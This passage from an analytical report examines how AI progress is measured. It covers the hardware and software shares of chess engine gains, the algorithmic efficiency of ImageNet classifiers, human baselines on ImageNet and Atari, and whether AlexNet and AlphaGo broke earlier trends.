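The gain from speed also shrank as Stockfish got stronger. Halving its speed reduced its strength by 309 points at the slowest setting and only 32 at the fastest. Hardware may therefore explain more of the progress in the 1980s than in recent years, even if computers improved equally fast in both periods.

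Running a modern program on a simulated old machine doesn't show how an old program would do on a modern one. Some programming improvements help at any speed, but others are only worth having on a fast computer, and a test on an old machine would make them look useless. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments on this subject.

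Hippke first tested Stockfish against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he couldn't estimate the gap. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power (range 30 to 35) to play as well as the newer one. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over those eight years, and an increase of that size gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points.

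Hippke compared these 189 points with the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. The team's figure was higher because playing a program against its earlier versions exaggerates its progress. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress and software the rest.

This probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps come from tests intended to put the two versions on equal hardware, so the gain from faster processors should be added to them. If the gap would be equally large on a faster machine, hardware accounts for 189 of 568 points (33%) using CCRL's figure, or 189 of 820 (23%) using the team's. Comparing computing power gives 38%, because hardware contributed three doublings and software five. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the shares might differ at tournament speed.

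Hardware accounts for a larger share of progress in estimates that cover longer periods. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Adamczewski compared chess programs at a fixed processor speed and found that hardware had been about twice as important as software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49–94% of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, to computing power. Since computing power and programs both improve over time, their effects may be hard to separate statistically. Experiments like Hippke's can separate them more easily, but his main comparison covers only eight years of one program's history.

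### How much computation AlexNet's accuracy requires

Image classifiers do most of their computation during training, when they go through the labelled photographs many times. Researchers can therefore fix a level of accuracy and count the arithmetic operations needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, mostly using existing open-source versions of well-known networks. For each network, they multiplied the operations per photograph by the number of photographs in a training pass and by the number of passes needed to match AlexNet.

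The computation required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the usual rate of progress in computer chips, would have made a given amount of computation about 11 times cheaper. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took about 2.6 times as much computation, so its overall gain was smaller.

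Hernandez and Brown don't give an error range, but they show how much some of their choices matter. AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its makers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold, which still implies that the computation required halved about every 17 months. Changing the newer networks' training schedule often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made little difference to their final accuracy. The computation required to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, halved every 17 months.

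The measurement also starts only after a system has reached the chosen accuracy. It therefore leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself, even though matching AlexNet with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of computation. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown think the factor of 44 may greatly underestimate the progress in methods.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises work by Florian Dorner, who used published training curves to measure how much practice programs need to play Atari games. Dorner found that newer methods reach a given score with far fewer samples of play. This doesn't necessarily mean they use less computation, since a program can do more calculation on each sample.

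### A statistical model of ImageNet scores

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a model to their 124 systems instead of retraining them. It predicts top-1 accuracy from the year, the computation used in training and the number of training photographs:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(photographs)

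Computation and the number of photographs are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. C measures effective computation and D measures effective data, so a low value of either keeps accuracy down. The year is a proxy for better methods, so its coefficient of 0.159 means that newer systems make better use of the same computation.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods halve the computation required every nine months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. This interval corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.4-fold to tenfold, a range far too wide for confident forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that methods improve at a constant rate, because they have too little data to tell whether the rate changed.

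The two studies' results differ partly because they consider different accuracies. When Erdil and Besiroglu used their model to repeat the fixed-accuracy calculation, the halving time was 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% but only 0.67 months for 88%. Early methods might need almost unlimited computation to reach 88%, so nearly all the progress appears to come from better methods. The studies also cover different systems, since Erdil and Besiroglu excluded those designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

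### Why the split depends on the order of changes

Even a perfectly accurate model doesn't give a unique split between methods and computation. Take AlexNet and an imaginary system from 2022, trained with 1,000 times as much computation on the same number of photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula predicts the following top-1 accuracies:

| | AlexNet's computation | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
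| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| Methods of 2022 | 81.0% | 85.3% |

The total gain is 24.6 percentage points. If we increase the computation first, it adds 14.3 points, or 58% of the gain, and the new methods then add 10.3. If we change the methods first, they add 20.3 points, and more computation then adds only 4.3, or 17.5%. Better methods and more computation can correct many of the same mistakes, and we attribute those corrections to whichever change we make first.

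Erdil and Besiroglu deal with this by averaging over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value. In the example, computation gets about 38% of the credit and methods 62%. For real systems they also include the amount of data, which makes six possible orders. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, they attribute 65% of the improvement to methods and 35% to computation. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger network, methods get 42%, computation 44% and data 15%. The share for methods is lowest, at 25%, between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, two later networks. The averages divide the credit fairly, but they don't predict what would have happened if computers had stopped improving in 2012. That prediction would require the accuracy of 2022's methods on AlexNet's computation.

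The choice of scale matters here too. In the formula, ten years of better methods add 1.59 to C, and 1,000 times as much computation adds 1.06. Measured in effective computation, better methods therefore account for 60% of the gain, whichever change is counted first. The share is the same in either order only because the formula assumes that a year's progress in methods is worth the same multiple of computation for small and large systems.

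Some evidence goes against that assumption. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a small network from 1989 and more than halved its error by adding modern techniques one at a time, without additional computation or data. But a miniature version of a newer design, the Vision Transformer, performed poorly when he gave it the same amount of computation. Part of the progress in methods may therefore depend on larger computers. Christiano wanted to find out whether this is also true of chess.

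### Spending and researchers

Computation can grow without machines getting faster. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law accounts for only about a tenfold increase over that period. The rest came from spending more money and using many chips at once. Where Erdil and Besiroglu attribute a large share of progress to computation, that share may therefore reflect bigger budgets as much as better hardware.

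Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, also consider the number of researchers. They compare several measures of progress, including chess ratings, image-classification scores and an index of 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, with a standard formula from economics:

output = A × (computing power)^0.20 × (researchers)^0.80

A stands for productivity. According to this formula, doubling computing power without hiring anyone raises output by about 15%. Computing power has doubled roughly every two years, which alone would double output every ten years.

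The formula matches the growth in papers and patents fairly well, but benchmark scores have risen faster. Douglas and Verstyuk report doubling times of about 2.5 to 3 years for these scores, including chess. A doubling time for chess makes sense only on an exponential scale such as Felten's ExpElo. On that scale, it would correspond to about 40 to 48 Elo points a year, which is close to Grace's rate.

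The exponents are less informative about chess or images than they may seem. Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.80 from the share of research organisations' output that goes on pay, and used it for every measure of progress. They had only 22 observations for chess and 12 for image classification. Their split also measures something different from Erdil and Besiroglu's, because researchers need computers to develop better methods. Some of the progress that Erdil and Besiroglu credit to methods may therefore also have depended on faster machines.

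## Placing human performance on the scale

"Human level" is a definite point on a scale only if we know which people took the test, how they had trained and what conditions they worked under. On ImageNet, measured top-5 errors for individual people range from 26% for a casual volunteer to 5.1% for someone who had practised on 500 photographs. The winning programs took about four years to get from 26% to 5.1%, so the year in which machines overtook people depends on which person we choose.

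### The human error of 5.1% on ImageNet

The organisers of the ImageNet competition wanted a human score to compare with GoogLeNet, the winner in 2014. They built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. A person could pick five categories per photograph. Untrained people often missed the right category because they didn't know it was on the list. The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who practised first.

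The first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. In nearly half of those mistakes, the second annotator overlooked the right category.

The widely quoted 5.1% is therefore one person's score. It was measured on 1,500 photographs, so its margin of sampling error is about 1.1 percentage points either way. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, whose subtitle claims that its network surpassed human-level performance, reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015. A lead of 0.16 points is far too small to show that the network was better than even this one annotator. That year's competition winner had an error of 3.57%, which is more convincing evidence that a network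 could outperform the annotator.

A slightly different human reference would also have changed the date at which programs reached human performance. About a quarter of the first annotator's mistakes came from not knowing that a category was available, and without those mistakes the error rate would have been about 3.9%. Both annotators labelled 204 of the photographs, and they both failed on only five, or 2.4%. No competition winner had an error rate that low until 2017, although the comparison favours the annotators, who had ten guesses between them.

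The best available figures for untrained people come from an informal test in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Five people, including some friends of the researchers, tried the task with no time limit and worked on each photograph for as long as their patience lasted. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The 2011 competition winner beat the weakest of the five by a fraction of a percentage point. AlexNet was the first winner to beat the median, in 2012, and no winner beat the strongest until 2014.

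### A longer test with five trained labellers

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent about a year on a more thorough comparison. Three of them first marked 182,597 answers that 72 programs had given on some 40,000 photographs as right or wrong. A photograph could have several right answers, which removed the main reason for allowing five guesses, so a labeller or program needed only one. Allowing five can make some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so anyone who sees a turtle can name them all.

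Five labellers trained for two months on a set of 3,000 photographs, with immediate feedback on difficult groups such as terriers, monkeys and rays. They wrote a guide to 431 categories and got help from a dog-show judge. For the test, each labelled 2,000 photographs over four weeks, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers built by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. They could consult 100 example pictures per category. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all categories and for the 590 that are inanimate objects.

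| | All, ImageNet | All, ImageNetV2 | Objects, ImageNet | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015 design) | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best program tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

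On the original ImageNet photographs, the best program did better than two of the labellers and worse than three. Shankar and colleagues describe the latest programs as on par with their best labeller, though a photograph-by-photograph comparison favours labeller E (p = 0.037). On the newer photographs, all five labellers beat the program, whose accuracy fell by almost six points, while no labeller's score changed by more than one. The program had trained on a billion Instagram photographs, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the drop.

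People and programs also found different photographs hard. All five labellers got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of them of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 programs got the same 27 wrong, 19 of them of objects, including a cup and a nail. Overall accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends on the mix of categories, and the dataset's 118 dog breeds greatly lower people's scores.

The labellers had all co-written the paper and helped decide which answers were right. This could raise the human scores, because a labeller who shares the reviewers' idea of a category will agree with them more often. To limit this, Shankar and colleagues kept the three labellers who had checked answers away from the photographs for six months before training, and in the final review they hid which answers were the reviewers' own. Labellers D and E, who had not seen the test photographs beforehand, still did better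 than the best program. The scores are a poor guide to ordinary people's accuracy. They also don't set an upper limit for human accuracy, since Shankar and colleagues expect longer training to improve it.

### A games tester and the world records on Atari

The human reference for normalised Atari scores usually comes from DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN, a program that learned to play from the screen image and the score. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, the reference player was a professional games tester. The tester was paid to play dozens of games and had not been chosen as the best player of any of them.

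*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* sets 100% at the best human scores registered on a game-records website, instead of at the tester's scores. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of 2017, had a median of about 200% on that scale, which looks superhuman, but 4.2% on the new one, and it beat the record in only two games. An improved version, tested under stricter rules, had a median of 3.1% on the new scale, so in half of the games it covered at most about 3% of the distance from random play to the record.

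Playing time also affects how programs compare with human records. Researchers usually stop a game after 5 or 30 minutes, whereas people took several hours to set many of the records. In an easy game such as Atlantis, where a good program never dies, a 30-minute limit allows about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. The same Rainbow program, retrained under the stricter rules, beat no records in 5 minutes, one in 30 minutes and three without a limit.

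By 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 had beaten the human tester in all 57 games of the standard set. A year later, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, at least 35 of the 57 world records still stood. The review also objects to the amount of practice needed for such scores. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, equivalent to 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than the console had existed.

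World records are a very demanding reference. Each is the best single result of a player who may have specialised in that game, while researchers generally report a program's average over many attempts. Some records may also be impossible to reach within the 30-minute limit that the review recommends. The tester is a reasonable reference for competent play across many games, but a program has to be compared with specialists before anyone calls it superhuman.

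### Thinking time in chess

People and chess programs both play better with more time, but they may not gain equally. If programs improve by 50 rating points a year, we can estimate how a change in thinking time moves the date on which they overtake people:

delay in years = d × (h − m) / 50

Here d is the number of times both sides' thinking time doubles, h is the number of points a person gains from each doubling, and m is the number a program gains. Chess programmers estimated m at about 60. If h were 100, a figure chosen only for illustration, games eight times as long would delay the overtaking by 2.4 years, and games one-eighth as long would bring it forward by the same amount. If h and m were equal, the time control would not affect the date.

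In slow games, h may have been larger than m, because a strong player can use extra time to follow a few promising lines deeply, while early programs had to spread it over a rapidly growing number of positions. A program could therefore be stronger than a champion in five-minute games but weaker in games played by post. If the program gets eight times as long and the human gets no extra time, the program gains 180 points and overtakes the human 3.6 years earlier. A computer eight times as fast has the same effect, so a date for programs overtaking humans at chess should specify the machine as well as the time control.

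### How long programs took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) belongs to a series of studies of how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. The results for four tasks are as follows:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program at about 800 Elo points | 2006: Rybka's rating passes Kasparov's | about 49 |
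| Go | before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012: AlexNet beats the median of five untrained people | 2015: a network beats the 5.1% error | 3 |

The chess study gives a span of 49 years. Ending it at Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would give 40, but winning a match doesn't prove that a player has the higher rating. The start date is less certain, because it comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced graph shows a program above 1,000 points in about 1950. The definition of a beginner makes more difference than either date. AI Impacts puts beginners at 800, average players at 1500 and professionals at 2200. At 50 points a year, programs would need 27 years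 to get from the average player to Kasparov's 2851, but only 13 from the lowest professional level.

For Go, the period measured in the study ends in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. AI Impacts reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half. This holds only if results between two programs carry over to a human opponent, which is doubtful because games against earlier versions tend to exaggerate progress. Ending the period with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016 would shorten it by only a year. Starting it with the first Go program in 1968, rather than in 1987, could lengthen it to as much as 49 years.

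In StarCraft, players build and command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years for AI to cross that range, though its start and end dates are 20 years apart. The start date relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it concerns the original game, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II. The end date marks AlphaStar's 5–0 win in December 2018 over MaNa, a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. The win therefore shows that AlphaStar played at a high professional level, but not that it could beat every human player.

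Many observers objected that AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed. In 2019 DeepMind limited the program to 22 actions per five seconds and made it move a camera around the map as people do, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. This version ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so more than 100 people could still have ranked above it. The end date moves by a year if we require fairer conditions, and beyond 2019 if the program must beat the best player.

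The ImageNet crossing time changes the most, relative to its length, when the human reference points change. If the second annotator, with an error of 12.0%, were the upper reference, programs would have crossed the range in one year, from 2012 to 2013. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defines a beginner as someone with about twice the 5.1% error and superhuman performance as half that error, which gives four years, from 2013 to 2017. With labeller E from Shankar and colleagues' test as the upper reference, the best program of 2020 had not crossed the range after eight years.

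### Is the human range a narrow band?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has argued that human abilities occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* sets out the argument and criticises it. Human brains are almost identical compared with those of other animals or with the range of possible minds, so the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein may look large only because people mostly compare themselves with one another. If crossing that gap also takes little engineering effort, an AI system will spend a long time below every human and then pass nearly all of them quickly. People would notice little progress until the system entered the human band, and would then be surprised.

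If the argument is right, programs should take much longer to reach the human range than to cross it. Progress on ImageNet seems to fit, since AI Impacts counts 14 years from an influential 1998 image classifier to the level of untrained people, and three more to the level of the trained annotator. However, if the count starts at the first ImageNet competition in 2010, programs spent only two years below the human range.

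The Atari results support the argument if the games tester represents human ability. Researchers introduced the benchmark in 2012, DQN reached the tester's level in many games by early 2015, and Agent57 passed it in the last of the games five years later. The results give the argument little support if world records mark the top of the human range. The median record is 44 times as far from random play as the tester's score, and most records remained unbeaten after AI had passed the tester's scores.

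Chess and Go are evidence against the view that human performance occupies a narrow band of the scale. The first complete chess program may have played like a human beginner, in which case chess programs spent almost no time below the human range and 49 years inside it. Go programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level and more than 30 to cross the human range. AI Impacts (2020) also gives more than 30 years for draughts programs to cross it. Moving the end points of these periods by a few years would not reverse any of the comparisons.

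AI Impacts acknowledges that its best examples are board games, which on one view are exceptions. StarCraft and poker weaken that view. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, programs for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, were better than average in 1997 but did not become unbeatable until 2015. But these are all games, where skill may vary more because some people have practised for decades. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so how well people could do on ImageNet may be unknown.

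The number of years programs took to cross the human range is also an imperfect measure of its width, because it depends on how fast they were improving. Image classifiers crossed their range while computing power and the number of competing teams were growing rapidly. With the resources of the 1970s, the same improvement would presumably have taken much longer. Comparing the time below the range with the time inside it reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if progress sped up in between.

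The similarity of human brains is weak evidence that the band of human performance is narrow. AI Impacts points out that harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but adding a random part wouldn't necessarily improve it. By the same reasoning, large differences between people are weak evidence that the band is wide in terms of engineering effort.

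The argument also needs a single scale for ranking humans and programs. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on such a scale, usually with humans as the benchmark. Even within ImageNet, the ranking depends on which photographs are counted. Labeller A did worse than the best program over the full set of original photographs but better on those of objects.

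Even when the human range is wide, AI progress can surprise people who pay attention only to the top of that range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took about twenty years to go from losing to children, despite a large head start, to beating Lee Sedol. They took only about six months to go from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating him. Most of the earlier progress was at amateur levels, where Go programmers could follow it but few other people were looking.

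## Testing whether an advance broke the trend

An advance can surprise people without breaking a trend. To test whether it broke one, researchers extend the earlier trend to the date of the advance and measure how far ahead of it the new result is. AI Impacts, the research group that timed how long programs took to cross the range of human performance, has done this for 38 trends, including building heights and the speed of transatlantic messages.

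### Counting the years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which a result came early:

years ahead = (new value − last value) / yearly gain − years since last value

yearly gain = (last value − first value) / years between them

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend until then was two units a year. The trend predicts 610 units today, so a result of 800 is 190 units, or 95 years, ahead. For exponential growth, the calculation uses the logarithms of the values. Because the formula subtracts the years since the last record, a century's worth of progress made at once after a century without any doesn't count as a jump.

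Whether an advance broke the trend depends heavily on which curve is used for the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that fits their acceleration. AI Impacts usually considers only straight lines and exponential curves.

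The result also depends on how much of the earlier record the trend covers. The researchers find no jumps of ten years or more in land speed records when they fit a single line to all of them, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years when they divide the record into several periods. They usually start a new trend only after two unusually fast results in a row.

AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years ahead of the previous trend, and "large" if it is at least a hundred years ahead. These thresholds suit trends that run for centuries, but they are very demanding for AI. If chess programs had been improving by 50 Elo points a year, one would have to gain 550 points in a single year to be ten years ahead. A researcher also judges whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend, since a surprising point means little if the earlier points were few or erratic. AI Impacts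 found 88 jumps of ten years or more, and judged that only 20 of them clearly departed from an established trend.

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump of over a hundred years that passed the test. This share is more like an upper limit than a typical rate, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Only two of the trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, concern AI, and neither contains a ten-year jump.

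### Chess in 2008

The best rating on the Swedish SSDF list rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, by about 50 points a year. The largest jump AI Impacts found on the list was in 2008, when the best rating was four years ahead of the trend. That implies a gain of roughly 250 points in one year.

The SSDF had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz one with 2 GB. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1. Ratings on the CCRL and CEGT lists also rose sharply at about that time, although those groups had not changed their hardware, so the new program must explain part of the SSDF's jump. The SSDF's jump was about 120 points bigger than theirs, and the average program on the SSDF list also gained 120 points at the time. Because these two figures agree, it is fairly credible that the new computer contributed about half of the jump.

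That leaves some 130 points for the program, which should be compared with progress from software alone. Grace estimated that at about 25 points a year, so 130 points is about five years of software progress in one year, and Deep Rybka 3 was again about four years early. Measured against the 50-point trend, it would be only one to two years ahead, but that trend includes gains from faster hardware. The SSDF list also exaggerates the hardware part of the jump, because it takes in several years of processor improvements at once whenever the group changes its standard machine.

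### AlexNet in 2012

AlexNet won the third ImageNet competition in 2012. The two earlier competitions provide the minimum number of data points from which AI Impacts will calculate a trend. Their winning error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%, and AlexNet's was 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the improvement on three scales. The table reconstructs the calculation and adds the error rate AlexNet would have needed to be ten years ahead of the trend.

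| Scale | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Error predicted for 2012 | Years ahead | Error needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of error | 2.4 | 9.4 | 23.4% | 2.9 | below zero |
| Natural logarithm of error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 23.6% | 4.1 | 9.7% |
| Photographs per error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 23.8% | 5.7 | 13.3% |

AlexNet beat the predicted error by about seven percentage points on every scale, but the number of years it was ahead of the trend varies by a factor of two. AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible, since each percentage point is harder to gain as the error falls. When error is measured in percentage points, the ten-year test could not have found a jump, because even a program that made no mistakes would have been only 9.75 years ahead.

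The trend is also very fragile, because it consists of a single difference of 2.4 points between two winners. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years ahead measured in percentage points and 11.8 years ahead measured in photographs per error, which is over the threshold. If it had been one point lower, the figures would have been 1.5 and 3.2 years. A different set of entrants in 2011 could easily have changed the winning error rate by that much.

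Many authors give AlexNet's error as 15.3% instead of 16.4%. Its makers submitted one entry trained only on the competition's photographs, which had an error of 16.4%, and another that also used photographs from the wider ImageNet collection, which had an error of 15.3%. With the 15.3% figure, AlexNet was 3.4, 4.9 or 7.1 years ahead of the trend, depending on the scale.

Sarah Constantin nevertheless called AlexNet a discontinuity, which doesn't really contradict AI Impacts. She meant that her logarithmic graph showed a break, however many years it represented. AI Impacts asked whether AlexNet was ten years ahead of the trend from the two earlier competitions, and a four-year jump is visible on a graph but falls short of that threshold.

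The other 2012 entries support Constantin, since every team except AlexNet's got at least 25% of the photographs wrong. But later results look more like faster progress than a single leap. The winning error fell by only 9% in 2011, but by more than a quarter in each of the next four years. If it had kept falling at the 2011 rate, it would have been about 18% in 2015 instead of 3.57%.

Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that this combination is common. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

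### AlphaGo's rating against earlier programs

Go is not among the 38 trends. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs, "adjusted for hardware", a particularly important case to check. Ratings from Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, allow a rough version of the calculation. They played AlphaGo against the strongest existing programs at five seconds a move and anchored the rating scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2908. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are the chips that ran AlphaGo's neural networks.

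| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 1929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 1888 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 1298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | 1148 |

Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with about one amateur dan, so AlphaGo was about four dan stronger than Crazy Stone on one machine and five dan stronger on many. Its lead looks bigger in the handicap games, where a head start of four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 150 a stone. That would put AlphaGo six stones ahead on one machine and eight on many. Since Go programs had gained about one stone a year over three decades, AlphaGo came roughly four to eight years early. Brundage, who thought it might have been "a few years ahead of schedule", was probably about right. Like AlexNet, AlphaGo would miss the ten-year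 threshold, even on the highest estimate.

These ratings are imprecise. AlphaGo on one machine won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone had a four-stone head start. That implies a lead of 210 points, but AlphaGo's rating is 364 points higher than Crazy Stone's with the head start. An error of 150 points would change the result by up to a year.

### How much of the lead came from hardware

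Brundage's main objection to the comparison is that AlphaGo ran on a much bigger computer. He found no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs at all. He argues that the rating gap compares the best that a small team can do on a small computer with the best that more than a dozen leading researchers can do on a huge one. Silver and colleagues had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, at two seconds a move:

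| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, from amateur to professional strength. The single-GPU version was only about 250 points, or one dan, stronger than Crazy Stone. Brundage infers that AlphaGo's advantage on equal hardware was much smaller than the headline figure.

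However, more than half of the 1,000 points came from adding a second GPU. The version with one GPU still ran 40 search threads, which all relied on that GPU to evaluate positions. It was probably badly balanced, and a version designed for one GPU might have played considerably better. Its rating is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaGo's methods would have performed on a rival's computer.

Another of DeepMind's experiments shows how little the hardware could do without the new methods. AlphaGo has a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that estimates who is winning. It also judges positions by quickly playing them out to the end of the game. When Silver and colleagues removed both networks and ran the rest of the program on a machine with 48 CPUs, its rating fell from 2890 to 1457, almost 500 points below Crazy Stone. With only the policy network restored, its rating was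 2416.

The split between hardware and methods depends on which we add first, as it does for ImageNet. If we add the hardware first, we attribute the whole gain of 1,433 points to the networks, because the version without networks would not have benefited from GPUs. If we first add the networks on one GPU, we attribute 724 points to them and 709 to the other seven GPUs. These figures are approximate because they combine ratings from games played at different speeds.

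Brundage overstates the networks' contribution when he writes that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search, the method of looking ahead through possible moves. Without any search, the policy network had a rating of 1517, which is higher than Pachi's but lower than Crazy Stone's or Zen's. The version that outperformed them all left out only the quick playouts and still used tree search.

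We can also estimate how strong Crazy Stone would have been on AlphaGo's computer. Going from 32 to 1,202 CPUs is a little over five doublings. At about 100 points per doubling, the figure Grace cited for Go, Crazy Stone would have reached about 2450. That is 690 points, or three dan, below AlphaGo. This estimate is probably too high, since each doubling adds less as programs get stronger.

### What the other adjustments leave unexplained

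Brundage also adjusts for the date of the comparison. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server in January 2016, one dan above the version in DeepMind's tournament. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had gained two or three dan in a few months to reach 5 dan. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, but far fewer CPUs. A neural network and many GPUs evidently didn't guarantee AlphaGo's strength.

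The adjustment for data is harder to justify. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games on KGS, and Brundage thought this large collection might explain some of AlphaGo's strength. He had not checked what data other programs used. The version of AlphaGo from October 2017 learned without human games and was stronger, so the collection was not essential to the approach. DeepMind used computing power to generate the value network's training data, another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

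DeepMind's AlphaGo team was far larger than its rivals' teams, such as Facebook's, which had one or two people. Members of DeepMind's team also knew computer Go well and built some knowledge of the game into the search. Brundage therefore thinks people should have expected unusual progress.

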